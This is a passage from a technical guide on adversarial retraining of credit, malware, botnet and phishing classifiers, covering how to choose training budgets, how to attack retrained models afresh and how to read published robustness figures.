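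In Calzavara and colleagues' comparison, TREANT, their method for building trees with the attacker in mind, did best when the training and attack budgets were equal, but it was already close to its best when the training budget was much smaller. Adversarial boosting, which adds altered inputs to the training data and is therefore the closest of the methods to retraining, improved slowly at first and needed larger training budgets to reach its best, which was still below TREANT's. The results of a third method, robust trees, rose and fell unpredictably. The comparison was published only as curves, so there is no exact figure for how close TREANT came to its best at the smaller budgets.

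Their figures for equal budgets are exact. On the credit card data, every change cost 10 units, and the ROC AUC under attack was:

| Budget in training and test | Changes allowed | Adversarial boosting | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| 30 | 3 | 66.1% | 74.5% |
| 40 | 4 | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| 60 | 6 | 62.2% | 74.4% |

Adversarial boosting lost almost 13 points between the smallest and largest budgets, even though its defence budget always matched the attack budget. Matching the budgets therefore does not guarantee protection. The training method must also make good use of the adversarial examples the attack generates.

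One possible explanation for TREANT's results is that training with a small budget was enough to make its trees avoid features that the attacker can change. It would then matter little how far the attacker can change those features. This would fit the credit card data, where even the smallest budget allows any one of the possible changes. It fits the wine data less well, because a budget of 20 allows only an increase in alcohol, so training with it would not have steered the trees away from the other features. Calzavara and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

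If this explanation is right, small defence budgets should work best when a classifier has plenty of information that attackers cannot alter. The one-feature detector has no such information, so training it with a budget of 1 achieved nothing.

### Image experiments on the training budget

Researchers have varied ε more systematically on images. These have no domain constraints, so the results are only a guide for loan or malware classifiers. In the experiments below, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

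Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, trained networks with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked them all with a budget of 8. Training at 4 gave the most robust network, ahead of training at 8. Training at 1 or 12 did worse. Their exact accuracies for the two middle values were:

| Training ε | No attack | 20-step attack | 100-step attack | 200-step attack with another loss |
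|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.0% | 63.1% | 60.1% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 90.8% | 54.6% | 52.9% | 51.7% |

On photographs of house numbers, training at 4 also beat training at 8, by 45.7% to 40.9% under the strongest attack in the comparison.

This result may not support a general rule of training at half the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, the smaller budget's advantage shrinks from 8.5 points to 5.9 as the attack gets stronger, and a still stronger attack might reduce it further. All the attacks compared follow gradients, and the training method was designed to make gradients small, which can make such attacks fail even when evasions still exist. The method also alters both the training images and their labels, so its best ε may not suit ordinary adversarial training.

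The poor result at 12 may have a separate cause, gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although evasions still exist. Wang and Zhang generated each training image with a single gradient step, and they noticed that this led to masking at budgets such as 12 or 16. Training with a more careful attack might have given a better result at the same ε.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, compared training budgets of 8 and 16 for four methods on the same photographs. PGD training is the standard form of adversarial training. FAT stops each training attack early, TRADES trains the network to give similar answers to the original and altered images, and AWP also perturbs the network's own parameters during training. Against a strong gradient attack, the results were:

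| Method | Training ε | No attack | Attack at 8 | Attack at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% |
| PGD training | 16 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| FAT | 8 | 84.4% | 48.4% | 15.2% |
| FAT | 16 | 75.3% | 47.7% | 22.9% |
| TRADES | 8 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16 | 71.6% | 40.9% | 15.9% |

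Doubling the training budget from 8 to 16 reduced ordinary accuracy by between 5 and 16 points for every method, and also reduced robust accuracy against attacks with a budget of 8. Against attacks with a budget of 16, the larger training budget improved robust accuracy for PGD training and FAT, but TRADES and AWP did better when trained at half the attack budget. The best ratio of training budget to attack budget therefore varied by method, even with the same photographs and the same attack, so a single ratio is unlikely to suit loans, botnets and malware.

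### When a larger change also changes the correct label

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to wrong labels. At a budget of 16, an attack can make a picture of a frog look partly like a deer, but its training label is still "frog". The network is then trained to give the same answer to pictures that a person would describe differently.

Malware doesn't have this problem in the same form. A malicious program that still runs is malicious however much the attacker has edited it, so its label stays correct. But its features can match those of a benign file, as they did in the one-feature detector at a budget of 3. In that case the features don't contain enough information to separate the two files, and relabelling would be a mistake.

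The label in the lending data records whether the borrower repaid, and a borrower who would have defaulted on a $10,000 loan might well repay one of $4,000. An attack budget of 0.2 allows roughly that reduction. If the defender adds the smaller loan to the training data as a default, the label may be wrong, and the classifier will learn to reject some applicants who would have repaid. Before raising the defence budget on data like these, it makes sense to separate changes that only disguise the applicant, such as a false statement of income, from changes to the loan itself.

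Addepalli and colleagues propose a method that handles large budgets in two ways. It keeps ε at a quarter of its final value for the first quarter of training, then raises it steadily. Late in training, it also replaces the fixed label for some of the altered images with a mixture of the network's predictions for the original image and for a heavily altered one. They report higher robustness than existing methods at budgets of both 8 and 16.

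It would be easy to raise ε gradually in retraining too, by giving the attack a slightly larger budget each round. The mixed labels would be a bad idea for malware, because they would train the detector to treat a well-disguised malicious file as partly benign.

### Perturbation and search effort

An attack can fail because every change that would evade the classifier exceeds the perturbation budget, or because the search stopped before finding one within it. A defence can cause either kind of failure, and the only way to tell which is to vary the perturbation budget and the search effort separately.

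On the loan network, Simonetto and colleagues found that MoEvA2 needed 12 generations to reach an 84% success rate before any defence and 100 afterwards. (They describe this as ten times as many, though the ratio is closer to eight.) The perturbation budget was the same in both cases, so most applications still had feasible evasions within it, but these had become harder to find.

Retraining on C-PGD's examples gave a weaker form of this protection. It lowered MoEvA2's success rate in the early generations, but the benefit shrank as the search went on. A defender who stopped the test early would have overestimated the protection.

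How much a delay helps the defender depends on how hard each attempt is for the attacker. Someone with a copy of the classifier can run eight times as many generations overnight. Carlini and colleagues argue that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. But if the attacker has to submit every candidate to the lender as an application, the lender can see that there are eight times as many. The defender can then reasonably treat the extra search effort as protection, unless the attacker can build a good substitute model and search on that instead.

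Search effort also matters in the attack used for training, and the defender has to repeat that search in every round. Wang and Zhang compared two image networks trained with the same ε of 8, one on a seven-step attack and the other on a two-step attack with larger steps. Under a 100-step attack, the first network was 47.2% accurate and the second 46.2%, so training on the longer attack improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

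Cutting the training attack to a single step was dangerous. When that step always started from the original image, the trained network scored 99.1% against the same attack but 0% against a seven-step one. Starting from a random nearby point instead raised accuracy against the seven-step attack to 46–48%. A defender who wants a training attack that needs less computation should therefore try reducing its steps before reducing ε, and check the result with a much longer attack.

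According to Carlini and colleagues, the number of steps an attack needs generally grows in proportion to the distance it may travel, ε, if the step size stays the same. An attacker with four times the distance budget may need four times the steps to use it. If a test raises ε without adding steps, the success rate can level off because the search is too short, and the classifier will look more robust to large changes than it is.

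### Budgets in money and effort

Distance is a convenient budget because a program can compute it, but it often has little to do with what limits an attacker. If the software scales the two possible loan terms to 0 and 1, switching between them is a change of size 1, five times the attack budget that Simonetto and colleagues allowed, yet the applicant only has to tick a different box. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware, where the size of the change may not matter as long as the program keeps working.

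Calzavara and colleagues replace distance with a list of rules. Each rule names a feature, the values at which the attacker may change it, the size and direction of the change, and a cost. The attacker can apply the rules in any order, and repeatedly, until the total cost reaches the budget. This handles one-way changes, which distance cannot express because it treats an increase and a decrease alike. For the income data, the rules were:

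| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Someone who has never worked claims to work without pay | 1 |
| Someone divorced or separated claims never to have married | 1 |
| Give "other service" as the occupation | 1 |
| Lower the level of education by one | 20 |
| Add up to $2,000 of capital gains | 50 |
| Add up to 4 working hours a week | 100 |

The experiments tested budgets of 30, 60, 90 and 120. As a cost budget grows, new kinds of change become possible at certain thresholds. Nobody with a budget of 90 can alter their working hours, so a classifier trained at 90 is never trained on examples with altered hours. At 120, that change becomes possible, as does a second increase in capital gains.

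The robust trees method had a ROC AUC under attack of 85.5% when its training and test budgets were both 90, but 52.8%, barely above chance, when both were 120. The new kinds of change that the larger budget allows may explain the drop, although Calzavara and colleagues don't investigate this, and TREANT's score barely changed. A defender testing a range of budgets should include values just above each threshold at which a new kind of change becomes possible.

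The usefulness of rules like these depends on how realistically they set the amount of attack budget each change uses. Calzavara and colleagues chose the features after examining their importance and the distribution of their values, but they don't explain why four extra working hours should use twice as much of the budget as $2,000 of capital gains. For a real system, people who know how the fraud works would have to set these amounts.

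Even for images, there is more than one way to measure the size of a change. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat the brightness of a picture as material that the attacker moves around, and measure a change by how much is moved and how far. Shifting a picture one pixel to the side is a small change by this measure, though it can alter individual pixels completely. With a budget equivalent to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel, their attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

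Adversarial training with the same measure raised accuracy under attack to 76%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 80.7%. Wong and colleagues also attacked a network trained to guarantee robustness to small changes in every pixel. The attack lowered its accuracy only from 66% to 61%, so training against one measure gave some protection against the other, though this network was much less accurate before the attack.

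We can also use costs to judge whether an attack is worth carrying out. Suppose the first suspicious call takes 1 hour to remove from a malware file, the second takes 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. Each hour costs the attacker $100, and a file that evades the detector earns them $500.

At the original threshold of 4.5, the six-call file needs two removals, which cost $300 and leave a profit of $200. Altering either of the other two files would cost more than it earns. After retraining with a budget of 2, the six-call file needs three removals, which cost $700, so altering it would lose money. The defence therefore deters an attacker who wants to make a profit, but an attacker who can remove three calls and doesn't mind the loss can still evade it. If a successful file earned $800 instead of $500, altering the six-call file would be profitable again.

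The attack in RAD leaves an input unchanged when no evasion is worth its cost. Its budget can also differ from one input to the next. A fraudster willing to spend a tenth of the loan on forged documents has $3,500 for a loan of $35,000 and $100 for a loan of $1,000. A single ε would set the same budget for both loans, so the training attack would be too weak for the large loan or too strong for the small one.

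A budget based on attacker effort becomes outdated as changes get easier to make. Once somebody writes a tool that removes suspicious calls automatically, the next attacker can make a third removal with almost no effort. A defender should therefore also test the classifier assuming that each change takes much less effort than currently estimated.

### Choosing the defence budget

No published ratio can replace a sweep on the defender's own data. One way to organise it is as follows:

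1. List the changes an attacker can make and estimate the cost of each. From these, work out the largest alteration that would still be worthwhile, and convert it into the ε that the attack algorithm uses. If a realistic attack is available, run it on a few dozen inputs and measure how far it moves them.
2. Train several copies of the classifier with different defence budgets, for example a quarter, a half, and the whole of that ε, along with one copy trained on the original data alone. As in the pilot, use the same number of adversarial examples for each retrained copy, because a larger budget usually produces more of them.
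3. Attack every copy afresh at a range of attack budgets, including some above the estimate. Let the search run longer at larger budgets.
4. Plot the success rate of each copy against the attack budget, and record its false alarms and its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

An adversarial example found at a small budget is also valid at every larger one, so the defender should count it as a success at those budgets too. If the raw success rate falls as the budget rises, as it did for CAA on one loan network, the attack has a fault.

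Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every input. This needs adjusting for constrained data, because the attacker may be unable to turn some inputs into anything the classifier accepts. For instance, the loan data have 19 features that only the lender controls, and an applicant cannot change them at any budget. A curve that levels off below 100% may reflect these limits or a weak attack, and a second attack of a different type can help distinguish the two.

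A sweep that attacks five copies of a classifier on 200 files at seven budgets would take 70 hours at the 36 seconds per example that MoEvA2 took on malware. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for each input, which starts with the middle budget and moves up after a failure or down after a success. With seven budgets, this takes three attacks per file instead of seven and cuts the total to 30 hours. A genetic algorithm can fail by chance, so some of the failed attacks are worth repeating.

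The final choice depends on how common each kind of attacker is and how much false alarms matter. Suppose that half of the attackers facing the one-feature detector can remove two calls, 30% can remove three and 20% can remove four. Averaging the success curves with these weights gives:

| Defence budget | Threshold | Average success rate | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 4.5 | 57% | none |
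| 2 | 3.5 | 23% | none |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7% | one in three |

Raising the training budget from 1 to 2 is clearly worthwhile, but raising it from 2 to 3 is harder to justify if attacks are rare. For every 1,000 benign files and 10 altered ones, the second increase would stop fewer than two further evasions and cause about 333 false alarms. The defender would do better to train with a budget of 2, accept that some attackers who can remove three or four calls will get through, and look for another feature that separates altered files from benign ones.

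## Attacking the retrained classifier and reading the success rate

To find out how well a retrained classifier resists evasion, the defender has to attack it again. A low success rate is good evidence of resistance only if the attack was strong. The rate may also be low because the search stopped too soon, or because the test used examples made to evade the old classifier.

### The order of the test

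1. Set aside malicious inputs before the first round of retraining, and don't use them to choose ε, the number of rounds or the threshold. Near-copies of training files, such as variants of the same malware, should stay out of the test set.
2. Give the attacker the retrained model. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the whole defence works, because a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. Here that includes the new parameters, the threshold and any filter in front of the classifier.
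3. Attack the original and the retrained classifier with the same inputs, constraints and budgets. If the attack fails against the original too, it cannot measure what retraining achieved.
4. Repeat this at several budgets, and let each search run until extra effort finds nothing new.
5. Add at least one attack that played no part in the retraining and works differently. PGD and the basic iterative method, an older gradient attack, differ in little more than PGD's random start, so running both adds almost nothing.
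6. Check the label, distance and constraints of every output with a program separate from the attack. Count an input as evading if any of the attacks succeeded on it.

Counting an input as a success if any attack works on it can change the result a lot. Suppose one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 inputs and another on 40, with 10 in common. An attacker who tries both can evade the classifier with 60 of the inputs.

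### Old examples and fresh attacks

Replaying the examples made against the original classifier takes almost no time, but it doesn't measure how often new attacks on the retrained classifier succeed. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured both on CIFAR-10. They added 50,000 adversarial images to the 50,000 original training images, retrained the network, and tested it on adversarial versions of held-out images. They then attacked the retrained network again. They call the success rate the "fooling ratio".

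| Attack | Fooling ratio before retraining | Replayed images labelled correctly | Fooling ratio of a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.1% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |

GAP adds one fixed pattern to every image. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool both search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The replay results are nearly identical for all three attacks and do not predict how well a fresh attack will do.

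Retraining may still have helped despite the 99% success rates. Thakur and colleagues state no distance limit for DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, and an attack without a limit should succeed on almost any classifier. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distance such an attack needs instead of its success rate. The retrained network may have forced larger changes, but Thakur and colleagues report no distances. GAP did have a limit, and its fresh attack became much less successful after retraining.

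In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with images of breast tissue. Their retrained model handled 90% of the known adversarial examples, but the researchers could generate new ones "without much difficulty". They give no success rate for the new ones.

The one-feature malware detector shows why replaying old adversarial examples overstates a retrained classifier's robustness. An attacker who can remove up to three calls, and stops as soon as a file evades the original threshold of 4.5, reduces the files with 6 and 7 calls to 4. Retraining with a budget of 2 moves the threshold to 3.5, which is enough to catch both altered files because they were just below the old threshold. In a fresh attack on the new detector, the same attacker reduces the six-call file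 to 3 calls and evades detection.

Replay is still useful as a check on the training. If the retrained classifier mislabels many examples it was trained on, the retraining has failed and a new attack is not needed yet.

### Running the attack for long enough

The attack's search effort needs checking before anyone reads its success rate. Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of generations that MoEvA2, their genetic search, could run against undefended networks:

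| Network | Generations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 50 | 95.45% |
| Loans | 100 | 97.48% |
| Loans | 200 | 98.45% |
| Botnet traffic | 100 | 12.92% |
| Botnet traffic | 500 | 99.48% |
| Botnet traffic | 1,000 | 100% |

A researcher who used the loan setting of 100 generations on the undefended botnet network would have reported a robust accuracy of about 87%. Simonetto and colleagues noticed in a trial run that the search was stopping too early, because the classifier's score was still falling slowly at the end. Plotting that score is useful because it can reveal an unfinished search even when no input has evaded the classifier yet.

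Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate rises. On the loan data, going from 100 to 200 generations added about one percentage point, so by this test the search was nearly finished at 100. But Simonetto and colleagues published these figures only for undefended networks, and retraining can slow the search, as it did on the loan data. The defender therefore has to repeat the test on the retrained classifier.

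### Misclassified, feasible, or both

For each attacked input, Simonetto and colleagues record whether the attack found an example that was feasible and within budget, whether it found one that the classifier mislabelled, and whether a single example met both conditions. Only the last is a successful attack. For MoEvA2 against undefended random forests, the results were:

| Dataset | Feasible and within budget | Misclassified | Both at once |
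|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 99.98% | 61.84% | 41.51% |
| Botnet traffic | 100% | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Malware | 100% | 100% | 39.30% |
| Phishing addresses | 100% | 32.06% | 31.89% |

The figures in the malware row can all be true because the search returns many candidates per input. Every malware file had a feasible candidate and a candidate that evaded the forest, but for most files no single candidate did both. The misclassification rate alone would therefore overstate the attack's success rate by a factor of two and a half on malware, but hardly at all on phishing addresses.

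The first column says little about this attack, because the unaltered copies with which MoEvA2 starts already count as feasible and within budget.

### Which inputs count

A success rate is a share of something, and papers differ on what. Some attack only the inputs that the classifier labels correctly to begin with, while others include those it already gets wrong. Retraining can change the first group, which makes a comparison before and after treacherous. Suppose the test set has 1,000 malicious inputs:

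| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Of these, evading after the attack | 450 | 240 |
| Success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Still caught, out of all 1,000 | 45% | 36% |

The success rate has fallen by ten points, yet the retrained classifier lets more malicious inputs through, both with an attack and without one. The conversion between the last two rows is

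robust accuracy over all malicious inputs = share caught before the attack × (1 − success rate)

Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives robust accuracy only over the inputs the classifier caught before the attack. Robust accuracy over all malicious inputs is that figure multiplied by the share caught before the attack. For the retrained classifier, this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36%.

Benign inputs can distort the figure further. If the test set also has 1,000 unattacked benign inputs, and the original classifier labels 98% of them correctly, its accuracy "under attack" over the whole set is 71.5%, although it catches only 45% of the malicious inputs.

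Papers sometimes leave it unclear which images a success rate is a percentage of. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, Thakur and colleagues report a fooling ratio of 22% for a fresh GAP attack on a retrained network that already mislabels 27.6% of unaltered images. The ratio is therefore almost certainly not the share of all images mislabelled under attack, so subtracting it from 100% would not give the network's accuracy under attack.

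A reported success rate can also be used to check how many inputs were counted. Simonetto and colleagues say they attacked 389 botnet inputs, but no whole number of successes out of 389 gives their reported 12.92%. With 387 inputs, 50 successes give that rate, and 385 give the 99.48% they report for 500 generations. Perhaps they left out two inputs that the network had already misclassified. Two inputs hardly matter here, but the same check could reveal a larger discrepancy elsewhere.

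### The sampling error of a small test

With n attacked inputs and a success rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%. For the tests by Simonetto and colleagues, it comes to:

| Dataset | Inputs attacked | Widest margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 4,000 | 1.5 |
| Malware | 1,308 | 2.7 |
| Phishing addresses | 1,129 | 2.9 |
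| Botnet traffic | 389 | 5.0 |

The formula is unreliable when the success rate is near zero, as it is after a successful defence. MoEvA2's success rate against the retrained botnet network was 0.8%, or about three of the 389 inputs. The formula gives a range from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to 1.6%. An exact binomial calculation gives about 0.2% to 2.2%. Even if the attack had failed on every input, a true success rate of up to about 0.8% would remain plausible, since the upper limit after zero successes is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs.

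These ranges account only for the random choice of test inputs. They assume that the inputs are independent, so they are too narrow if many records come from the same infected machine. Retraining with another random seed may also give a different classifier. Measuring that variation requires several retrained copies, because attacking more inputs on a single copy does not reveal it.

### Checking that the attack works

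Carlini and colleagues list tests that can expose a faulty attack. Besides the doubling test and the rule that a larger budget must never lower the success rate, these are the most useful for a retrained classifier:

| Test | Expected result | If the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one gradient step with many | Many steps do better | The step size or the code is probably wrong |
| Try random changes within the budget | They do worse than the attack | The attack is missing easy evasions |
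| Run an attack that needs no gradients | It does worse than a gradient attack | The classifier may be masking its gradients |
| Transfer examples from a similar, undefended classifier | They do worse than a direct attack | The direct attack needs improving |
| Attack a classifier known to be weak | The attack succeeds | The attack doesn't work |

The suggested random test tries a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred inputs. On loan data, nearly all of these changes would break the instalment equation, so the program should draw the loan amount, rate and term at random and calculate the instalment from them.

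The gradient test also needs adjusting, because constraints can defeat a gradient attack even when nothing masks the gradients, as they did with C-PGD on the undefended loan network. The change in the gap between the gradient attack's success rate and MoEvA2's after retraining is more informative. If the gradient attack's rate falls sharply while MoEvA2's stays the same, retraining has probably just made the gradients less useful.

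Carlini and colleagues call their list of recommendations "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence can meet every one, and some of the strongest known defences don't meet them all.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, shows how much a standard attack can miss. They circumvented all thirteen published image-classifier defences they examined. Most of the defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it enough.

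One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output jump, so the gradient is no longer useful for finding adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50% under attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 small random changes at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than adversarial training achieves alone. Presumably the attack used in training relied on the same useless gradients, so the network never learned from strong adversarial examples.

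The original evaluation also relied on transferred examples for its gradient-free test. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks cannot disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

Another of the thirteen defences detected adversarial images by adding noise and measuring how the network's class scores changed, with a reported detection rate of 71.4%. It caught images from standard attacks because they were either unusually close to the boundary between classes or unusually far past it. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image so that its scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. After they also allowed for the noise, the defence detected none of the altered images.

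A retrained classifier can have the same weakness if it has learned to recognise the patterns produced by one attack, as the forest retrained on AIMED may have done. In an adaptive test, the evaluator would find the features that became more important after retraining, prevent the attack from changing them, and check whether it can still evade the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

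Adversarial training has survived such scrutiny better than most defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in practice, but says that it doesn't protect against other kinds of attacker and that it lowers ordinary accuracy. This record comes from training that generates new attacks throughout, so it isn't evidence that a single pass of retraining is robust.

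### What current tools add

For tabular data, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) is a sensible starting point, because it can take as little as a fifth of MoEvA2's time. *TabularBench* (2024) uses CAA to compare defences for neural networks, including some more elaborate than standard adversarial training, under realistic constraints. But CAA's fast gradient stage may find little that MoEvA2 would miss on a hardened network. An earlier paper, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), found that CAA and MoEvA2 did about equally well in eight of nine tests on adversarially trained networks.

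The newest tools replace the single budget with a whole curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July, use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that alters the label. If d(x) is the smallest distance found for input x, then

robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs labelled correctly at first and with d(x) > ε

For the one-feature detector with its threshold at 3.5, d(x) is 3, 4 and 5 for the three malicious files, so one search per file gives the whole curve. With a real classifier, the attack may fail to find the smallest change, so the true curve can be lower than the measured one but never higher.

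No single attack finds the smallest change for every input, so Scionis and colleagues combine several and keep the best result for each input. They used 17 image classifiers to choose how many queries (passes through the network) each attack should get, then tested the combinations on 13 others. They compared the results with those of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that most image benchmarks use. With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack over the full range of perturbation sizes on all 13 classifiers for L1 distance, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞. At the L∞ perturbation limit usually used with AutoAttack, they did so on only five.

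The curves matter because the ranking of defences changes with the attack budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places. A claim that one retrained classifier is more robust than another may hold only at the budget tested.

Their method also saves time when a defender has several retrained copies to compare. More queries can only lower a curve, so a copy whose curve after 4,000 queries is already below another's after 12,000 can be dropped. (This assumes that the longer test came close to the other copy's true curve.)

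The published combinations contain only gradient attacks on images and ignore domain constraints, so they cannot test a random forest or keep a modified loan application feasible. But MoEvA2 already favours smaller distances as it searches. If the defender saves the closest feasible evasion for each input, one long run at the largest distance budget gives an approximate curve of success rate against distance budget for constrained data. A few separate runs at smaller budgets would show how accurate the curve is.

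### Reading someone else's claim

A reader who has only the paper can still ask:

1. Did the attack run against the retrained classifier, or did the authors replay old examples? Phrases such as "accuracy on adversarial examples" often leave this open.
2. How often did the same attack succeed before retraining, with the same inputs, constraints and effort?
3. Does the success rate level off as the search gets longer, on the retrained classifier as well as the original?
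4. Did a single example have to be feasible, within budget and misclassified? Who checked the constraints, and did anyone build a real file or message from the result?
5. What is the denominator? Multiply the percentage by the stated number of inputs and see whether the answer is close to a whole number.
6. How many inputs does the headline difference amount to, and how many retrained copies did the authors test?
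7. Which attack budgets did they use, and why those? A test at four times the defence budget may be demanding or trivial, depending on what an attacker can change.
8. Was any test attack different in kind from the training attack, and did anyone try to exploit what the classifier had learned?
9. What happened to false alarms and to detection of unaltered malicious inputs?
10. Can others download the retrained model and attack it themselves?

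A claim of robustness has no support if the test only replayed adversarial examples made against the original classifier, or if the attack never worked on that classifier. Omitting the curve of success rate against attack budget, or testing only a small sample, is less serious, and the claim may still hold for the budget and inputs tested.

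## Measured effects in credit scoring, botnet, malware and phishing detection

The most direct measurements of adversarial retraining under domain constraints come from a 2021 study by Simonetto and colleagues. They attacked six classifiers in four fields, ran the attack afresh after retraining, and counted only feasible examples as successes. Retraining stopped nearly all the attacks on one neural network, but 85% still succeeded against another. Later studies of other networks found that the results varied similarly widely.

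### Six classifiers before and after retraining

Simonetto and colleagues trained a neural network and a random forest on the loan and botnet data, but only a forest on the malware and phishing data:

| Dataset | Records | Share in the class attacked | ROC AUC, network | ROC AUC, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1.22 million | 20% | 72% | 72% |
| Botnet traffic | 198,000 | 0.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
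| Malware | 17,584 | 50% | – | 99.6% |
| Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 50% | – | 96.8% |

The credit classifiers are much weaker than the others. With a ROC AUC of 72%, they give many good and bad loans similar scores, so an attacker may need only a small change to cross the threshold.

Half of the benign programs in the malware data are packed, meaning their code is compressed or encrypted. Malware authors often pack their programs too, so a classifier whose benign training examples were all unpacked could learn to detect packing instead of malware.

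The attack in the test was MoEvA2, the genetic search, and the defenders had retrained each classifier once on MoEvA2's own examples. Its success rates were:

| Classifier | Before retraining | After retraining | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, network | 97.48% | 85.20% | 12.6% |
| Botnet traffic, network | 100% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Loans, forest | 41.51% | 3.90% | 90.6% |
| Botnet traffic, forest | 5.41% | 4.67% | 13.7% |
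| Malware, forest | 39.30% | 37.69% | 4.1% |
| Phishing addresses, forest | 31.89% | 22.14% | 30.6% |

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that adversarial retraining "remains an effective defense" against constrained attacks. This is true of the neural network for botnet detection and the random forest for credit scoring. It is only partly true of the random forest for phishing detection, where the number of addresses that evaded detection fell from 360 to 250 out of 1,129.

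It's hard to say the same of the botnet and malware forests. The botnet forest's improvement amounts to about three inputs out of 389, and the malware forest's to 21 files out of 1,308. Both are within the sampling error if we treat the tests before and after retraining as separate samples. An input-by-input comparison could detect a smaller effect, but it needs results for each input. The malware forest had plenty of room to improve, but the botnet forest had little because the attack rarely succeeded against it even before retraining.

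Retraining raised the credit network's robust accuracy from 2.5% to 14.8%, so 491 fewer loans out of 4,000 evaded it. This almost sixfold increase overstates the practical benefit, because the attacker would still succeed on about six loans out of seven.

The paper gives no false alarm rates for the retrained classifiers, so some of the gains could come from classifiers flagging more inputs of every kind, including legitimate ones. This matters most for the credit forest because, with a ROC AUC of 72%, it can't reject many more bad loans without also rejecting many good ones.

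### Training on the weaker attack

Simonetto and colleagues also retrained the credit network on examples from C-PGD, their gradient attack, and tested both retrained networks against both attacks:

| Attack in the test | No retraining | Retrained on C-PGD | Retrained on MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGD | 9.85% | 8.78% | 2.70% |
| MoEvA2 | 97.48% | 94.90% | 85.20% |

Training on C-PGD gave very little protection, even against C-PGD. Training on MoEvA2 gave better protection against both attacks. Similarly, training on REPLICANT protected Android detectors against APG better than training on APG did.

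The two training sets were the same size and came from the same loans, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. To match the sets, Simonetto and colleagues used only loans on which both attacks had succeeded. The MoEvA2 set therefore left out every loan that C-PGD couldn't turn into an evasion. Because the network wasn't retrained on MoEvA2's examples from these harder cases, the 85.20% may be a little too high. Adding them in a larger training set lowered the rate only to 82%.

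### What kept the credit network vulnerable

Retraining may have failed on the credit network because the attacker in the test had four times the distance budget of the training attack. But a fourfold gap is not enough by itself to defeat retraining. The botnet network faced the same ratio and ended at 0.8%, and the credit forest faced the same budgets on the same loans and ended at 3.90%.

Simonetto and colleagues varied the attack budget on the undefended credit network, but they tested the retrained network only at the larger budget. Their published success rate therefore doesn't show whether retraining worked within the budget used in training. Testing the retrained network at that budget would settle the question. A success rate of 10% would mean that retraining had worked within its own limits and that the attacker got through by exceeding them, while a rate of 80% would mean that the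 network had hardly learned to resist even the changes it trained on.

How well each classifier separated its classes before any attack may also matter. The botnet network did so almost perfectly, so retraining may have been able to move its boundary without misclassifying ordinary traffic, whereas the credit network's boundary could not move without adding errors. The amount of retraining data does not explain the contrast, because the botnet training set contains only about 1,060 malicious records, and each could contribute at most one adversarial example.

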